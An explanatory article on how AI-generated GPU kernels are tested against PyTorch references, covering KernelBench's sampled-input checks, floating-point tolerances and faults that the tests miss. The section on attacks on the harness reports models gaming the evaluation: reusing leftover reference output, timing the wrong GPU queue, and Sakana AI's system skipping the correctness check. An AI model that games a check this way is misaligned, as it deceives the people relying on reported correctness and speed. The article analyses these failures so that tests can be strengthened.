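# Weak test suites as correctness checks for AI-optimized code

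## How AI-optimized code is tested for correctness

AI-optimized code is software that an AI system has rewritten to run faster while doing the same job. Most of this work concerns GPU kernels, the small parallel programs that do the arithmetic in neural networks. Developers usually check a rewritten kernel by running it and a trusted version on the same few random inputs, and they accept it if the outputs roughly agree. This test takes little compute and catches most crude errors, but it can accept wrong code if the fault appears only on untested inputs or if the error is smaller than the allowed difference between outputs.

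### Kernels

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip with thousands of simple arithmetic units that work in parallel. A kernel is a GPU program that computes one operation, or several fused together. Its threads all run the same short code, each on its own share of the data. *KernelBench*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab web page that introduced the benchmark of that name, shows a kernel that a language model wrote to add two arrays of 128 numbers. Each thread computes its position, reads one number from each array and writes their sum. Threads come in blocks of 256, so half of them are not needed here, and a one-line guard stops them from writing past the end of the array.

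Most researchers don't write kernels themselves. They describe a neural network in PyTorch, a Python library, and PyTorch calls ready-made kernels one after another, many of them from NVIDIA's closed libraries. The sequence is often slow even when each kernel is fast, because every kernel reads its input from the GPU's large, slow memory and writes its result back there. A fused kernel does several steps in one pass and keeps the intermediate values in fast memory. The *KernelBench* benchmark paper (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports an AI-written kernel that fuses a matrix multiplication with a division, a sum and a scaling, and runs 2.6 times as fast as PyTorch.

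Other gains come from algebra. One task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix. The PyTorch version builds the whole diagonal matrix, zeros included, before multiplying. A generated kernel instead scaled each row by its corresponding diagonal entry and ran 13 times as fast.

Optimizing GPU kernels takes rare skill. FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for the attention layers of language models, appeared in 2022, five years after the Transformer architecture, and a version for NVIDIA's Hopper chips took two more years. The Stanford lab points out that at the scale of a service like ChatGPT, even a 5% speedup saves a noticeable amount of electricity and money. There is therefore a strong case for using AI to do this work, provided that somebody can check the result.

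### The optimization loop

An AI system that optimizes kernels starts from trusted PyTorch code, called the reference, whose output the new kernel must match. A language model writes a kernel, and a program called the harness compiles it, compares its output with the reference's, and times it. The model then receives any compiler errors, mismatches and timings, and tries again.

Ouyang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, beat PyTorch on 36% of tasks in the benchmark's middle level in a single attempt, and on 72% with ten rounds of feedback from error messages and timing profiles. Models have improved a great deal since then. In *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), which re-evaluates models under a modified test, GPT-5.5 produced passing kernels for 96% to 99% of the tasks at each level, though many ran no faster than PyTorch.

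Correctness in this loop is pass or fail, but speed can always improve. When a kernel passes, KernelBench's feedback prompt includes the message "Your kernel executed successfully and produced the correct output" and the running time, so only the time is left to work on. If a later change makes the kernel faster but introduces an error that the test doesn't detect, the change stays. Skipping work is one of the easier ways to save time, so a long search will tend to accumulate changes that skip necessary work unless the test catches them.

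### KernelBench's check, step by step

KernelBench has 250 tasks in three levels. Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as a convolution or a matrix multiplication. Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations that a kernel could fuse, and Level 3 has 50 complete networks, including AlexNet. Each task is a Python file with a reference class called Model and a function called get_inputs that generates the input arrays. In one of the original tasks, the reference multiplies a 256 by 131,072 matrix by a 131,072 by 256 matrix, and get_inputs fills both with draws from a standard normal distribution. The system under test must supply a class called ModelNew that performs the same computation as Model.

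The harness compiles ModelNew, calls get_inputs, and runs both classes on the same arrays. The kernel fails if the two outputs differ in shape (the array's dimensions). If the shapes match, PyTorch's torch.allclose compares the values element by element, and the kernel fails if any element is outside the tolerance. The harness runs this test five times, with new random values but the same shape each time, and the kernel must pass all five.

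The harness times both the kernel and the reference by making three warm-up runs and taking the mean of 100 measured ones. The benchmark's score, fast_p, is the fraction of tasks for which the kernel is correct and runs more than p times as fast as the reference. A kernel counts as correct if it passed the five trials.

The Stanford lab chose these limits knowingly. It did not ask for code that works at every shape because it wanted kernels tuned to particular shapes, which can be much faster than general ones. It capped trials at five to keep evaluation quick, but left that number adjustable.

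Ouyang and colleagues defend the number of test inputs with an experiment in which they ran 100 generated kernels on five inputs and then on 100. Fifty kernels passed every trial in both runs, and 19 returned wrong values in every trial. The other 31 failed to compile, crashed or returned an output of the wrong shape. No kernel passed some trials and failed others. *MultiKernelBench* (2025), which extends this kind of benchmark to chips from other manufacturers, reports the same pattern on two other platforms and concludes that a small number of tests is generally enough.

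The experiment shows only that trials six to one hundred probably add little if they resemble the first five. All hundred inputs came from the same generator and had the same shape, so the experiment does not show how the fifty passing kernels would handle larger values or an array one element longer.

### Floating-point numbers and rounding

The comparison has to allow some disagreement, because computers store most numbers inexactly. A floating-point number is written in binary scientific notation, with a sign, a significand that holds the leading digits, and an exponent that sets the scale. According to the KernelBench README, the team produced all of its reported results in fp32, a 32-bit format with 24 significand bits. After an operation, the hardware normally rounds the exact result to the nearest number that the format can hold. The error is then at most half a unit in the last place,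 and drisspg (2025) uses this bound to derive sensible tolerances for PyTorch tests. For fp32, half a unit is a relative error of at most 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006.

Shorter formats take less memory and run faster. Both fp16 and bf16 use 16 bits, but bf16 uses more of them for the exponent, which leaves it 8 significand bits to fp16's 11. As a result, bf16 can represent every whole number exactly only up to 256, and 257 rounds to 256, an error of 0.4%. However, bf16 has about the same range as fp32, whereas the largest value in fp16 is 65,504.

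In TF32 mode, the GPU's matrix units take fp32 inputs but use only the first 10 stored bits of each significand (11 counting the implied leading bit). If the hardware drops the remaining bits without rounding, the relative error can be up to twice that of fp16. According to PyTorch's documentation, TF32 is off by default for matrix multiplications but on for convolutions. A reference implementation that looks like plain fp32 code may therefore compute convolutions at lower precision.

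Rounding also makes the order of additions matter. In fp32, 16,777,216 plus 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so adding 1 twice changes nothing, but adding the two ones first gives 16,777,218. A parallel kernel splits a long sum among many threads and combines their partial totals. It often does this in a different order than PyTorch, so the last digits differ even though neither program is wrong. A test that required identical bits would reject many correct kernels.

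### The allclose formula and its tolerances

The function torch.allclose takes two arrays, which PyTorch calls input and other, and two tolerances. It returns true if every pair of elements satisfies

|input − other| ≤ atol + rtol × |other|

The absolute tolerance, atol, is a fixed allowance. The relative tolerance, rtol, adds an allowance proportional to the size of the number in the second array. In the matrix task above, each output element is a sum of 131,072 random products and has a typical size of about 362. With both tolerances at 0.01, an element of that size can be off by 3.63 and still pass, while an element near zero can be off by only about 0.01.

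Published accounts disagree on which output KernelBench puts second in its comparison call. Du, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Checker*, write the call with the reference first, which would make the relative tolerance scale with the kernel's output, yet they state the bound in terms of the reference. *MKEvolve* (2026) puts the kernel's output first and the reference second. The order makes almost no difference at these tolerances. If the reference value is 100, the kernel may return up to 101.01 when the reference is second and up to 101.02 when the kernel's output is second.

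The size of the tolerance matters far more, and it has changed between versions. The original benchmark set atol and rtol to 0.01, which the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab called "a generous threshold enabling precision changes and alternative algorithms". The rules therefore allowed undisclosed use of fp16. The lab's 2025 announcement of a revised version, *KernelBench v0.1*, describes larger problem sizes, repaired tasks and an optional function that draws inputs from several distributions, but mentions no change of tolerance. Later code sets the tolerance by number format: 0.0001 for fp32, and 0.01 for fp16 and bf16.

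According to a bug report on KernelBench, the project merged a change on 5 November 2025 that added support for several precisions but also introduced an error. The harness began converting whole-number class labels into floating-point numbers, which cause some of the reference programs themselves to crash, and it recorded the crash as a failure of the generated kernel.

| Format | Significand bits | Largest relative rounding error | Later KernelBench tolerance (atol and rtol) | Default rtol of PyTorch's assert_close |
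|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 24 | 0.00000006 | 0.0001 | 0.0000013 |
| TF32 | 11 | 0.0005 (0.001 without rounding) | none of its own | none of its own |
| fp16 | 11 | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| bf16 | 8 | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.016 |

The last column gives the defaults of assert_close, PyTorch's comparison function for tests, as reported in *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026). KernelBench's original relative tolerance for fp32 was about 7,700 times as loose as PyTorch's default, and its later one is still about 77 times as loose. For bf16, KernelBench's later relative tolerance is tighter than PyTorch's. A tolerance can also be too tight. *KernelBench-Verified* judges 0.0001 too strict for fp32 kernels that add in a different order, and uses 0.001 instead.

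Papers still refer to different versions of the KernelBench check. *KernelBench-Verified* gives the benchmark's default tolerance as 0.0001, while Du and colleagues, writing two months later, use a tolerance of 0.01 for the "official" check. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) also gives 0.01 as the common setting. For fp32, "passed KernelBench" can therefore refer to two tests whose tolerances differ by a factor of a hundred, and a pass rate means little unless the reader knows which test produced it. The number of trials varies less. Inspect Evals' *KernelBench*, an independent implementation of v0.1, also runs five by default and requires all of them to pass.

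Other benchmarks use similar checks. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) describes KernelBench, TritonBench and GEAK as checking a small sample of inputs at a fixed shape and tolerance, and *MultiKernelBench* adopts the five-input check and 0.01 tolerance unchanged. By contrast, the optimization system in *AutoKernel* (2026) times a kernel only after it has run at eight to ten sizes in three number formats, handled extreme values and awkward dimensions such as 1,023, and produced bit-identical results in three repeated runs.

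### What hangs on a pass

The check was first used to produce scores for a benchmark table. The Stanford lab also keeps a public leaderboard of the top five generated kernels for each task, and developers compare new models by how many of their kernels pass and how fast those run. In KernelBench's *Evaluation* notes, the team cautions that it does not inspect or endorse other people's kernels or results.

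Du and colleagues consider the use of correctness tests in reinforcement learning more consequential. Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts and adjusting it toward those that scored well. For kernel-writing models, the score depends on the correctness test, so every false accept, meaning a wrong kernel that passes, rewards the error it contains. Training pushes the model toward kernels that pass, but these may contain errors the test doesn't detect. The reward curve will look the same whether or not they do.

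Engineers also use the same verdict to decide which generated kernels to try in production. Shah and Shrestha audited 2,638 kernels that a public system had accepted and found 39.5% of them broken, mostly in how they handle infinite or undefined values. A benchmark can tolerate a faulty kernel, but an engineer who installs one introduces its errors into a running model, usually without any warning.

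### Weak tests and attacks on the harness

A test is weak if it accepts a wrong kernel even when the harness works as intended. The harness runs the kernel and compares its actual output with the reference, and the output passes. An attack on the harness bypasses this process, so the output compared or the work timed is not the kernel's own.

The v0.1 announcement lists several attacks that models have come up with. In one, the kernel computes nothing, but the harness reads its output from memory that still holds the reference's result, so the two match exactly. In another, the kernel runs in one GPU queue while the timer measures a different one, so the measured time is almost zero.

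These problems need different fixes. Tightening the tolerance won't catch a kernel that computes nothing, because the test is comparing the reference's output, left in memory, with itself. Clearing the memory between runs prevents this, but it doesn't catch a kernel that does the computation and gets large inputs wrong. Hard-coded shortcuts, such as returning a constant because the test inputs always lead to that constant, also count as a weakness of the test, because the comparison works as intended and better inputs would expose the fault.

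The best-known attack came to light in February 2025. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, announced a system called the AI CUDA Engineer (CUDA is NVIDIA's programming platform for GPUs) and reported that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as common PyTorch operations. Outsiders who ran the kernels soon found that some of the speedups did not exist. The company then acknowledged that its system had exploited the way the evaluation code handled memory to avoid the correctness check in some cases. Shah and Shrestha distinguish this episode, and similar tricks in another system called CUDA-L1, from the numerical errors they measure.

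Sakana AI later responded with a new benchmark, robust-kbench, and a revised system in which language models help filter out incorrect kernels. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* criticizes existing benchmarks for having exploitable loopholes and too little diversity in their testing conditions. Even with every loophole closed, such benchmarks would still test kernels under too narrow a range of conditions.

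## What it means for an optimized kernel to be equivalent

Whether an accepted kernel is faulty depends on what "the same output as the reference" means. It could mean the same bits, the same mathematical function, or something in between.

### Four standards

The strictest standard is exact equivalence: the kernel returns the same bits as the reference on every permitted input.

*Beyond atol and rtol* formally defines a looser standard, which accepts any output that a reference and a precision plan permit. The reference specifies the computation in exact real arithmetic, and the plan sets where the kernel must round and to which number format. A kernel that follows the plan is correct regardless of the order in which it adds numbers.

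An optimized kernel is mathematically equivalent to the reference if, ignoring rounding, both compute the same function over the real numbers. KernelBench instead checks whether their outputs agree within a tolerance on sampled inputs.

The ReLU operation returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. It never rounds, so exact equivalence is a reasonable demand, but a kernel can still fail to meet it. Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026), in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, had Claude Opus 5 write a fused kernel that ended in a ReLU. The model's code replaced every value below zero with zero and passed the rest through. Floating-point formats include a negative zero, which is not below zero. The kernel therefore returned −0 where the reference returned +0, and the proof system rejected it.

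torch.allclose would have accepted this kernel at any tolerance, because −0 and +0 differ by zero. The sign of a zero would never affect most programs, although dividing 1 by −0 gives negative infinity instead of positive infinity. The real numbers have only one zero, so the kernel is mathematically equivalent to the reference.

| Standard | What passes as a sum | What passes as a ReLU |
|---|---|---|
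| Exact equivalence | In general, only the reference's own order of addition and rounding | The same bits, including the sign of zero |
| Permitted by reference and precision plan | Any order, with the running total in the planned format | The input or zero, with either sign on the zero |
| Mathematical equivalence | Any order and any format, however coarse | The input or zero, with either sign on the zero |
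| Closeness on sampled inputs | Anything within tolerance on the inputs tried | A plain copy of the input, if every input tried was positive |

The table runs from strict to loose, but a kernel that is mathematically equivalent to the reference can still fail the looser test of closeness on sampled inputs. This happens mainly because computers round when they add floating-point numbers, so the order of addition can change the result.

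### Why the order of addition matters

Floating-point addition is not associative because each step rounds, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). For example, with a = 100,000,000, b = −100,000,000 and c = 1 in fp32, (a + b) + c gives 0 + 1 = 1, the exact answer. In a + (b + c), the sum b + c should be −99,999,999, but fp32 numbers of that size are 8 apart, so it rounds to −100,000,000 and the total is 0.

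Fast kernels have to reorder sums. Adding n numbers takes n − 1 additions in any order, but in a single chain each addition can't start until the previous one finishes. If the kernel adds the numbers in pairs, then adds the pair totals in pairs, and so on, it needs about log₂ n parallel rounds. For 1,048,576 numbers, that is 20 rounds instead of 1,048,575 steps.

*Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a GPU usually sums values. Each thread adds up the values it holds. The threads of a warp, a group of 32 that execute together, then combine their totals, and finally the warps combine theirs through fast on-chip memory. Changing the number of threads, or the number of values each one holds, changes which numbers are added together first. Developers tune these settings for speed, often with an autotuner, which times many configurations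 and keeps the fastest. When Yang and colleagues compared 144 configurations of one layer-normalization kernel, the outputs fell into nine groups that differed in their bits.

The PyTorch reference has the same problem. PyTorch's documentation does not guarantee that summing one slice of an array gives the same bits as summing the whole array and taking the result for that slice. A test that requires identical bits could therefore fail even when it compares PyTorch with itself.

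Matching a PyTorch matrix multiplication exactly also requires knowing the order in which cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed library, adds the products, which NVIDIA does not fully disclose. Yang and colleagues worked it out using the same kind of cancellation as the three-number example. They filled a row with zeros except for 1,024, −1,024 and a number so small that adding it to 1,024 leaves 1,024 unchanged after rounding. The output was the small number if the large ones had cancelled before it was added, and zero if it had been added to only one of them first. By moving the large pair along a row of 576 positions, they found that the library had split the sum into three parts of 192.

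### When identical bits are worth having

Some users do need outputs that match bit for bit. A language model can answer the same question differently depending on which other requests the server processes alongside it, because the batch size changes the order in which numbers are added. Reinforcement learning systems often use one program to generate text and another to score it, and small numerical differences between the two distort training.

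The slowdown from fixing the order varies. Yang and colleagues cite a loss of about 20% of matrix-multiplication throughput. Veit (2026), in *Kernel Contracts*, cites a loss of up to 37.9% for the backward pass of FlashAttention-3, the Hopper version of the attention kernel. The matrix kernels that Yang and colleagues wrote to copy cuBLAS's order lost less. On large multiplications, they ran at 56% to 93% of cuBLAS's speed, while kernels that PyTorch's compiler generated with no fixed order ran at 61% to 88%. Fixing the order therefore added little to the gap with cuBLAS.

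These kernels matched cuBLAS bit for bit on 110,753 of 110,813 random fp16 problem sizes on one NVIDIA chip. The other 60 exposed a bug in cuBLAS. In one affected case, each output is a sum of 8,648 products, which cuBLAS handles in 135 steps of 64, with 8 products left over. It assigns 15 steps to each of nine groups of threads, and no group takes the last 8 products. If both matrices contain only ones, cuBLAS returns 8,640 for every output instead of 8,648.

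PyTorch's ordinary matrix multiplication never takes this faulty path. But a test for exact equivalence with the library would reject a kernel that added all 8,648 products and accept one that dropped the same eight. Requiring exact equivalence means treating the reference's output as correct even when it results from a bug. That makes sense for reproducibility, but it's usually the wrong requirement when the goal is a correct answer.

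### Outputs that a precision plan permits

According to *Beyond atol and rtol*, a precision plan fixes the format of every stored value and every running total, and the accuracy of functions such as the exponential. It lets the programmer choose the order of each sum, how the kernel divides the work into blocks, and whether the hardware fuses a multiplication and an addition into one operation with a single rounding. A kernel that splits a sum into parts and stores the partial totals in a shorter format rounds more often than a plain sum, so it is correct only if the plan includes those extra roundings.

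For a given input, the permitted set contains every output that some kernel following the plan could return. With an fp32 running total, the permitted sums of 100,000,000, −100,000,000 and 1 are 0 and 1. A result of 0.5 is not permitted, even though it is closer than 0 to the exact answer, 1.

A single test input can miss a fault. In the same example, a faulty kernel that ignores the third number returns 0, which is a permitted output, so no test that accepts every permitted output can catch the fault with this input. A different input, such as 1, 2 and 3, exposes it. A tighter comparison helps only when the wrong output is outside the permitted set.

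The precision plan also determines whether an approximate function is acceptable. In the experiment by Browne and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Terra replaced CUDA's standard exponential, expf, with __expf, which is faster but less accurate. The proof system rejected the change because the two can return different bits. Under a precision plan, the change is acceptable if the error is within the limit the plan sets for exponentials. Under mathematical equivalence, the two are interchangeable because both represent the same function.

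The person writing the plan still has to decide whether the kernel should follow the intended mathematics or reproduce a trusted program's rounding. *Beyond atol and rtol* calls these accuracy mode and parity mode. They can conflict because the trusted program may be less accurate than the kernel. In one test, a normalization kernel from the Liger library returned 0.00146484 for an element whose double-precision value was about 0.00146491. PyTorch's bf16 reference returned 0.0018158, which is 24% too high, and the kernel failed PyTorch's default comparison with that reference.

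Liger's developers faced the same choice with GEGLU, an activation function. Their kernel was more accurate than the version in Hugging Face's widely used model library, which rounds an intermediate value to a lower-precision format. In December 2025 they added that rounding to their own kernel, which made it less accurate but closer to Hugging Face's. Both versions pass in accuracy mode. The paper's tool cannot distinguish them in parity mode either, because its error bounds around the added rounding step are too wide.

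Mathematical equivalence avoids these choices because it doesn't account for floating-point error. Martínez and Sorensen (2026), in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, produced formally verified kernels for all 100 Level 1 tasks in KernelBench, but could specify exact floating-point results for only 14, such as ReLU and taking a maximum. For the other 86, which include every matrix multiplication and convolution, they proved only mathematical equivalence.

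An algebraically correct formula can still fail in floating-point arithmetic. Browne and colleagues point to two formulas for the sigmoid function, eˣ / (1 + eˣ) and 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which are equal for every real x. In fp32, e¹⁰⁰ is too large to store and becomes infinity. At x = 100, the first formula therefore divides infinity by infinity and gives an undefined result, while the second gives 1.

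### A correct kernel that fails

KernelBench's fourth task multiplies a matrix by a vector. Martínez and Sorensen submitted one of the simplest correct kernels, in which each thread computes one output by adding its products from left to right. The benchmark rejected it and reported a maximum difference of 53.5 from PyTorch's output.

They then changed only the addition, using Kahan summation. After each step, the kernel calculates how much of the new number was lost to rounding and adds that amount back at the next step. The maximum difference fell to about 0.03. The two versions are mathematically equivalent, so the entire failure came from rounding.

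The error of 53.5 is a relative error of only about 0.0002 if the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, as Du and colleagues report for the official inputs. Each output in this task adds 2²⁰, or about a million, products that average a quarter, so a typical output is about 262,000. Martínez and Sorensen therefore can't be right to describe 53.5 as a striking error "on outputs of order one" if the inputs are uniform. The Kahan result supports this estimate, because neighbouring fp32 numbers just above 262,144 are 0.03125 apart, which makes its difference of 0.03 one unit in the last place.

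The verdict also depends on the size of the outputs, because larger outputs are allowed larger differences. With both tolerances at 0.0001, the allowed difference at 262,000 is about 26, roughly half the kernel's difference of 53.5, so the kernel failed. Under the benchmark's original tolerance of 0.01, the allowed difference would have been about 2,600, and the same kernel would have passed easily.

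Martínez and Sorensen's experiment strongly suggests that PyTorch's result is closer to the true one than the textbook kernel's, though they say this isn't obvious in advance. Kahan summation is very accurate, and PyTorch agrees with it almost to the last digit, so nearly all of the 53.5 comes from the textbook kernel. Rejecting that kernel is therefore a false reject by the standard of mathematical equivalence, and also under a plan that asks only for an fp32 running total. Someone who needed a relative error below 0.0001 would be right to reject it, but would have to write that requirement into the specification.

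Whether a kernel passes also depends on problem size and chance. When the researchers tried to reproduce the failure on another task with shorter sums, the plain kernel passed. Five AI-written matrix kernels failed the same check for a different reason, TF32's reduced precision.

### Two tasks that cannot be judged

In two of KernelBench's 50 full-network tasks, the reference is too inaccurate to serve as a standard. Du and colleagues found this by rerunning each official fp32 reference in double precision (53 significand bits instead of 24) and comparing the results using the benchmark's tolerance of 0.01.

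One of the tasks is a version of Mamba-2, a network for processing sequences. Its reference takes running sums of random parameters and raises e to them. Nothing keeps the sums small, so the outputs reach 10²⁰, and the exponential turns small rounding errors in a sum into large errors in the result. The fp32 reference exceeded the tolerance at 352 positions. Mamba's developers evidently knew this method was fragile, since they named the function segsum_unstable.

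The other is a U-Net, a network originally designed to segment images, in which each softmax feeds into a batch normalization. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that sum to 1, and over a long list those fractions are small and close together. Batch normalization subtracts their mean and divides by their spread, which magnifies the differences between them, including rounding errors. Here the reference differed from its own double-precision result by more than the tolerance at 9,379 positions, and by as much as 0.74. Du and colleagues had earlier rejected a kernel for this task that was closer to the reference than the double-precision result was.

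Neither task can meaningfully test whether an fp32 kernel is correct. An accurate kernel will disagree with the reference wherever the reference is badly wrong. A kernel can pass by making the same rounding errors as the reference, but that is little evidence that it is correct. If outputs were judged against the double-precision result instead, the official reference would fail.

The measurements by Du and colleagues show that this reference cannot be used to judge fp32 implementations on these tasks, but they don't support their broader conclusion that no fp32 implementation can be judged on them. A more stable algorithm might come close to the double-precision result even in fp32, but it would get no credit under the official check. KernelBench-Verified, the stricter re-evaluation, kept both tasks because its filter removes only infinite and undefined outputs, and 10²⁰ is neither. It also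 added hidden tests for both tasks.

### Unwritten duties

Developers want an optimized kernel that they can install without changing the program around it. That program may depend on more than accurate outputs for ordinary inputs.

Whether an optimized kernel is equivalent to the original may depend on how it handles NaN, the special value that marks an undefined result such as zero divided by zero. PyTorch's ReLU passes NaN on, so an engineer can see that something went wrong upstream. A ReLU built on CUDA's fmaxf function returns 0 instead, which hides the fault. Browne and colleagues also rejected five softmax kernels by GPT-5.6 Terra for using fmaxf to find the largest value in a row. This seems too strict, because an ordinary softmax still takes the exponential of the NaN and includes it in the row's sum, so the whole row becomes NaN either way.

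A program may also need the same output each time it runs. Some kernels let threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, so the last digits change from run to run. The program may need to handle other array shapes as well. Martínez and Sorensen's textbook kernel works only if the number of outputs is a multiple of 1,024. Given a 30 by 50 output, it would start enough threads for 1,024 elements and leave the other 476 unwritten.

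Finally, the program may read its input arrays again later. Martínez and Sorensen note that nothing in KernelBench stops a kernel from overwriting them. Their verified kernel for mean squared error overwrites the array of predictions, but they document this in its specification, so a caller can copy the array first.

The argument for enforcing such duties is that surrounding code already relies on them. An engineer who swaps in a faster ReLU has not agreed to lose NaN warnings. Veit adds that leaving these duties vague benefits kernel suppliers, because they can change the precision of a running total without contradicting any published claim.

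The argument against requiring a kernel to behave like its reference is that much of the reference's behavior is accidental. Veit cites tests in which batch normalization on AMD chips replaced NaN with values interpolated from nearby data, and an operation on Apple chips turned NaN into 0. Behaving "like PyTorch" would therefore mean different things on different machines. PyTorch's documentation gives an example in which the length of the vector (10²⁰, 10²⁰) comes out as infinity in fp32, although the true length, about 1.4 × 10²⁰, fits in the format. A kernel that scaled the numbers down first would return the right answer, and it would be unreasonable to fail it for that. Some requirements also slow the code down, and PyTorch itself does not always meet them. In its default mode, some of its operations give different results from run to run.

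Much of the disagreement goes away once it is clear what the verdict is for. In a benchmark, it is unfair to mark a model down for breaking a rule that was in neither the task nor the test. For an engineer deciding whether to install the kernel, fairness is irrelevant, because a hidden NaN does the same damage whether or not a rule forbade it. Most of the broken kernels in Shah and Shrestha's audit mishandled infinite or undefined values, so the audit is very useful to that engineer but is weaker evidence of how well the model followed its instructions.

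Veit proposes writing a kernel's duties into a contract. It would list the inputs the kernel covers, the reference, the tolerance and the test procedure, along with guarantees such as repeatable output. For example, Veit's contract for an attention kernel covers three sizes of one dimension and requires an error message for any other size, so the kernel can stay specialized without silently returning wrong numbers. Each contract must also come with a deliberately bad kernel that passes ordinary tests but breaks the contract. If the contract's own test doesn't distinguish that kernel from a good one, either the test is too weak or the contract is badly written.

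## Inputs, shapes and timings that the tests never try

A test checks only the runs it makes, however precisely the contract defines a correct output. By default, KernelBench runs each kernel five times, all at one array size, with values from one random generator and typically on a machine doing little else. A fault that appears only with a different value, size or order of execution won't show up in those runs.

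### What five passes can rule out

A fault that appears on a fraction p of random inputs survives n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A fault that appears on 10% of inputs survives five tests 59% of the time. Five tests have a 95% chance of catching a fault only if it appears on at least 45% of inputs.

| Tests passed | Faults ruled out at 95% confidence | Chance that a fault showing on 1% of inputs survives |
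|---|---|---|
| 5 | Those showing on more than 45% of inputs | 95% |
| 100 | Those showing on more than 3% | 37% |
| 1,000 | Those showing on more than 0.3% | 0.004% |

The developers of CUDA-L1, a system that trains a model to write kernels, test each kernel on 1,000 random inputs, according to Martínez and Sorensen.

The formula often understates how well five tests catch faults, because one test input can contain millions of numbers. Suppose a kernel processes each number separately and gets one in 100,000 wrong. An array of a million random numbers almost certainly contains at least one that the kernel gets wrong, so nearly every test exposes the fault. Many faults therefore appear in almost every test or in almost none. This probably explains why Ouyang and colleagues found no kernel that passed some trials and failed others.

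Some faults appear only at an input value so rare that even a large array may not contain it. Hardshrink is an activation function that, with its usual threshold, returns zero for inputs from −0.5 to 0.5 and leaves other inputs unchanged. *Racer* (Vu and Tan, 2026) examined kernels from production libraries and found a hardshrink that returns 0.5 instead of 0 when the input is exactly 0.5. Neighbouring fp32 numbers there are about 0.00000006 apart, so a random draw hits 0.5 about once in tens of millions of draws. A test array of a million numbers will usually miss the fault, but one as large as KernelBench's softmax input, with 1.6 billion numbers, would almost certainly expose it.

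### Values outside the sampled range

If the generator can't produce an input that exposes the fault, p is zero and the fault survives any number of tests.

In the version of KernelBench that Du and colleagues tested, the official inputs lie between 0 and 1. Because no input is negative, deleting a ReLU or an absolute value that a task applies directly to the inputs doesn't change the output. Code that finds the largest number in a row can also start from 0 instead of minus infinity and still pass, because this mistake changes the result only when every number in the row is negative.

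Inputs in the same range can't expose a missing overflow guard in softmax, which raises e to the power of each number in a row and divides each result by their sum. In fp32, eˣ overflows to infinity once x passes about 88.7, so a numerically stable kernel first subtracts the row's largest number from every entry. This keeps every exponent at or below zero and leaves the result mathematically unchanged. A kernel without the subtraction still passes when inputs are below 1, because no exponential exceeds 2.72. On a row containing 100, it divides infinity by infinity and returns NaN.

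A different input generator exposes only some of these faults. Values drawn from a standard normal distribution, which KernelBench originally used for at least some tasks, are negative half the time and would reveal the missing ReLU in the first test. But they almost never exceed 88, so a kernel that omits the subtraction would still pass. Du and colleagues observe that further random trials only add confidence to the result while missing the same faults.

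Large finite inputs can break kernels that pass the tests. Shah and Shrestha found such a kernel for RMSNorm, an operation that divides each number in a row by the row's root mean square. The kernel returned NaN when the input values were a million, although it had passed the standard check at both KernelBench's original tolerance and its later, tighter one.

Sometimes the inputs vary enough, but the operations after the faulty step hide the error. In *The Output-Space Hypothesis*, Biberstein, Devietti and Naik (2026) describe an example from Sakana AI's published collection of AI-written kernels. The task runs a convolution, takes the smallest value across 16 channels at each position, adds 64 of these minimums and applies GELU, an activation function that is close to zero for strongly negative inputs. The kernel's summing loop stops one step early, so it adds only 32 of the 64 minimums.

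With the official inputs, most of the minimums lie between −0.4 and −0.1, and the sum of 32 of them (the half-sum) usually falls between −10 and −4. GELU turns both the half-sum and the full sum into almost zero. For the outputs to differ by more than the tolerance of 0.01, the half-sum would have to be above about −2.7. When Biberstein and colleagues simulated 400,000 outputs, the half-sum never exceeded −3.7, and the two programs never differed by more than 0.0005. With sufficiently positive inputs, though, any of the outputs can be wrong.

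### How a kernel hides a NaN

NaN normally spreads through a calculation because adding to it or multiplying it gives NaN again. A comparison can stop it from spreading, because NaN > 0 and NaN < 0 are both false. A ReLU that returns x if x > 0 and 0 otherwise therefore turns NaN into 0, while one that returns 0 if x < 0 and x otherwise keeps the NaN. The two versions agree on every ordinary number, apart from the sign of a zero.

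CUDA's fmaxf function, given NaN and a number, returns the number. Browne and colleagues explain that this is by design and follows a rule in the floating-point standard. It does little harm in softmax, because the NaN reappears in the row's sum. Max pooling returns only the largest value in each window, so the NaN is lost.

Random test inputs never reveal this, because PyTorch's generators return only finite numbers and ordinary arithmetic on moderate numbers doesn't produce NaN. In a running model, a NaN typically comes from an earlier overflow, for instance when a kernel subtracts infinity from infinity.

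Tests that add NaNs to the inputs also need to change how they compare outputs. By default, torch.allclose treats two NaNs as different, so a correct kernel fails for returning NaN exactly where the reference does. Shah and Shrestha avoid this by placing NaNs and infinities at known positions in the input and checking that the output's non-finite values match the reference's in position and sign.

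Shah and Shrestha also describe a case where a visible NaN helped them find a problem. While they were training a 1.1-billion-parameter model with one of their own kernels, a NaN appeared near step 250. They traced it to a parameter that had drifted until the model's internal state grew without limit, and they fixed the formula. A kernel that replaced the NaN with an ordinary number would have hidden the problem.

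### Array sizes

Many generated kernels are written in Triton, a Python-based language in which a kernel loads data in blocks whose size must be a power of two. If a row has three numbers and the block has four slots, the programmer must choose a filler value for the empty slot. For softmax the right filler is minus infinity, because e to that power is zero and adds nothing to the total, whereas a filler of 0 adds e⁰ = 1.

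For a row containing 1, 2 and 3, the three exponentials add up to 30.19. A filler of 0 adds 1 to the total, making it 31.19, so every output is 3% too low. For a row containing −1, −2 and −3, the correct total is only 0.55, so the extra 1 nearly triples it and makes every output 64% too low. When rows are 256 wide, a block of 256 has no empty slots, so the same kernel is correct for every row.

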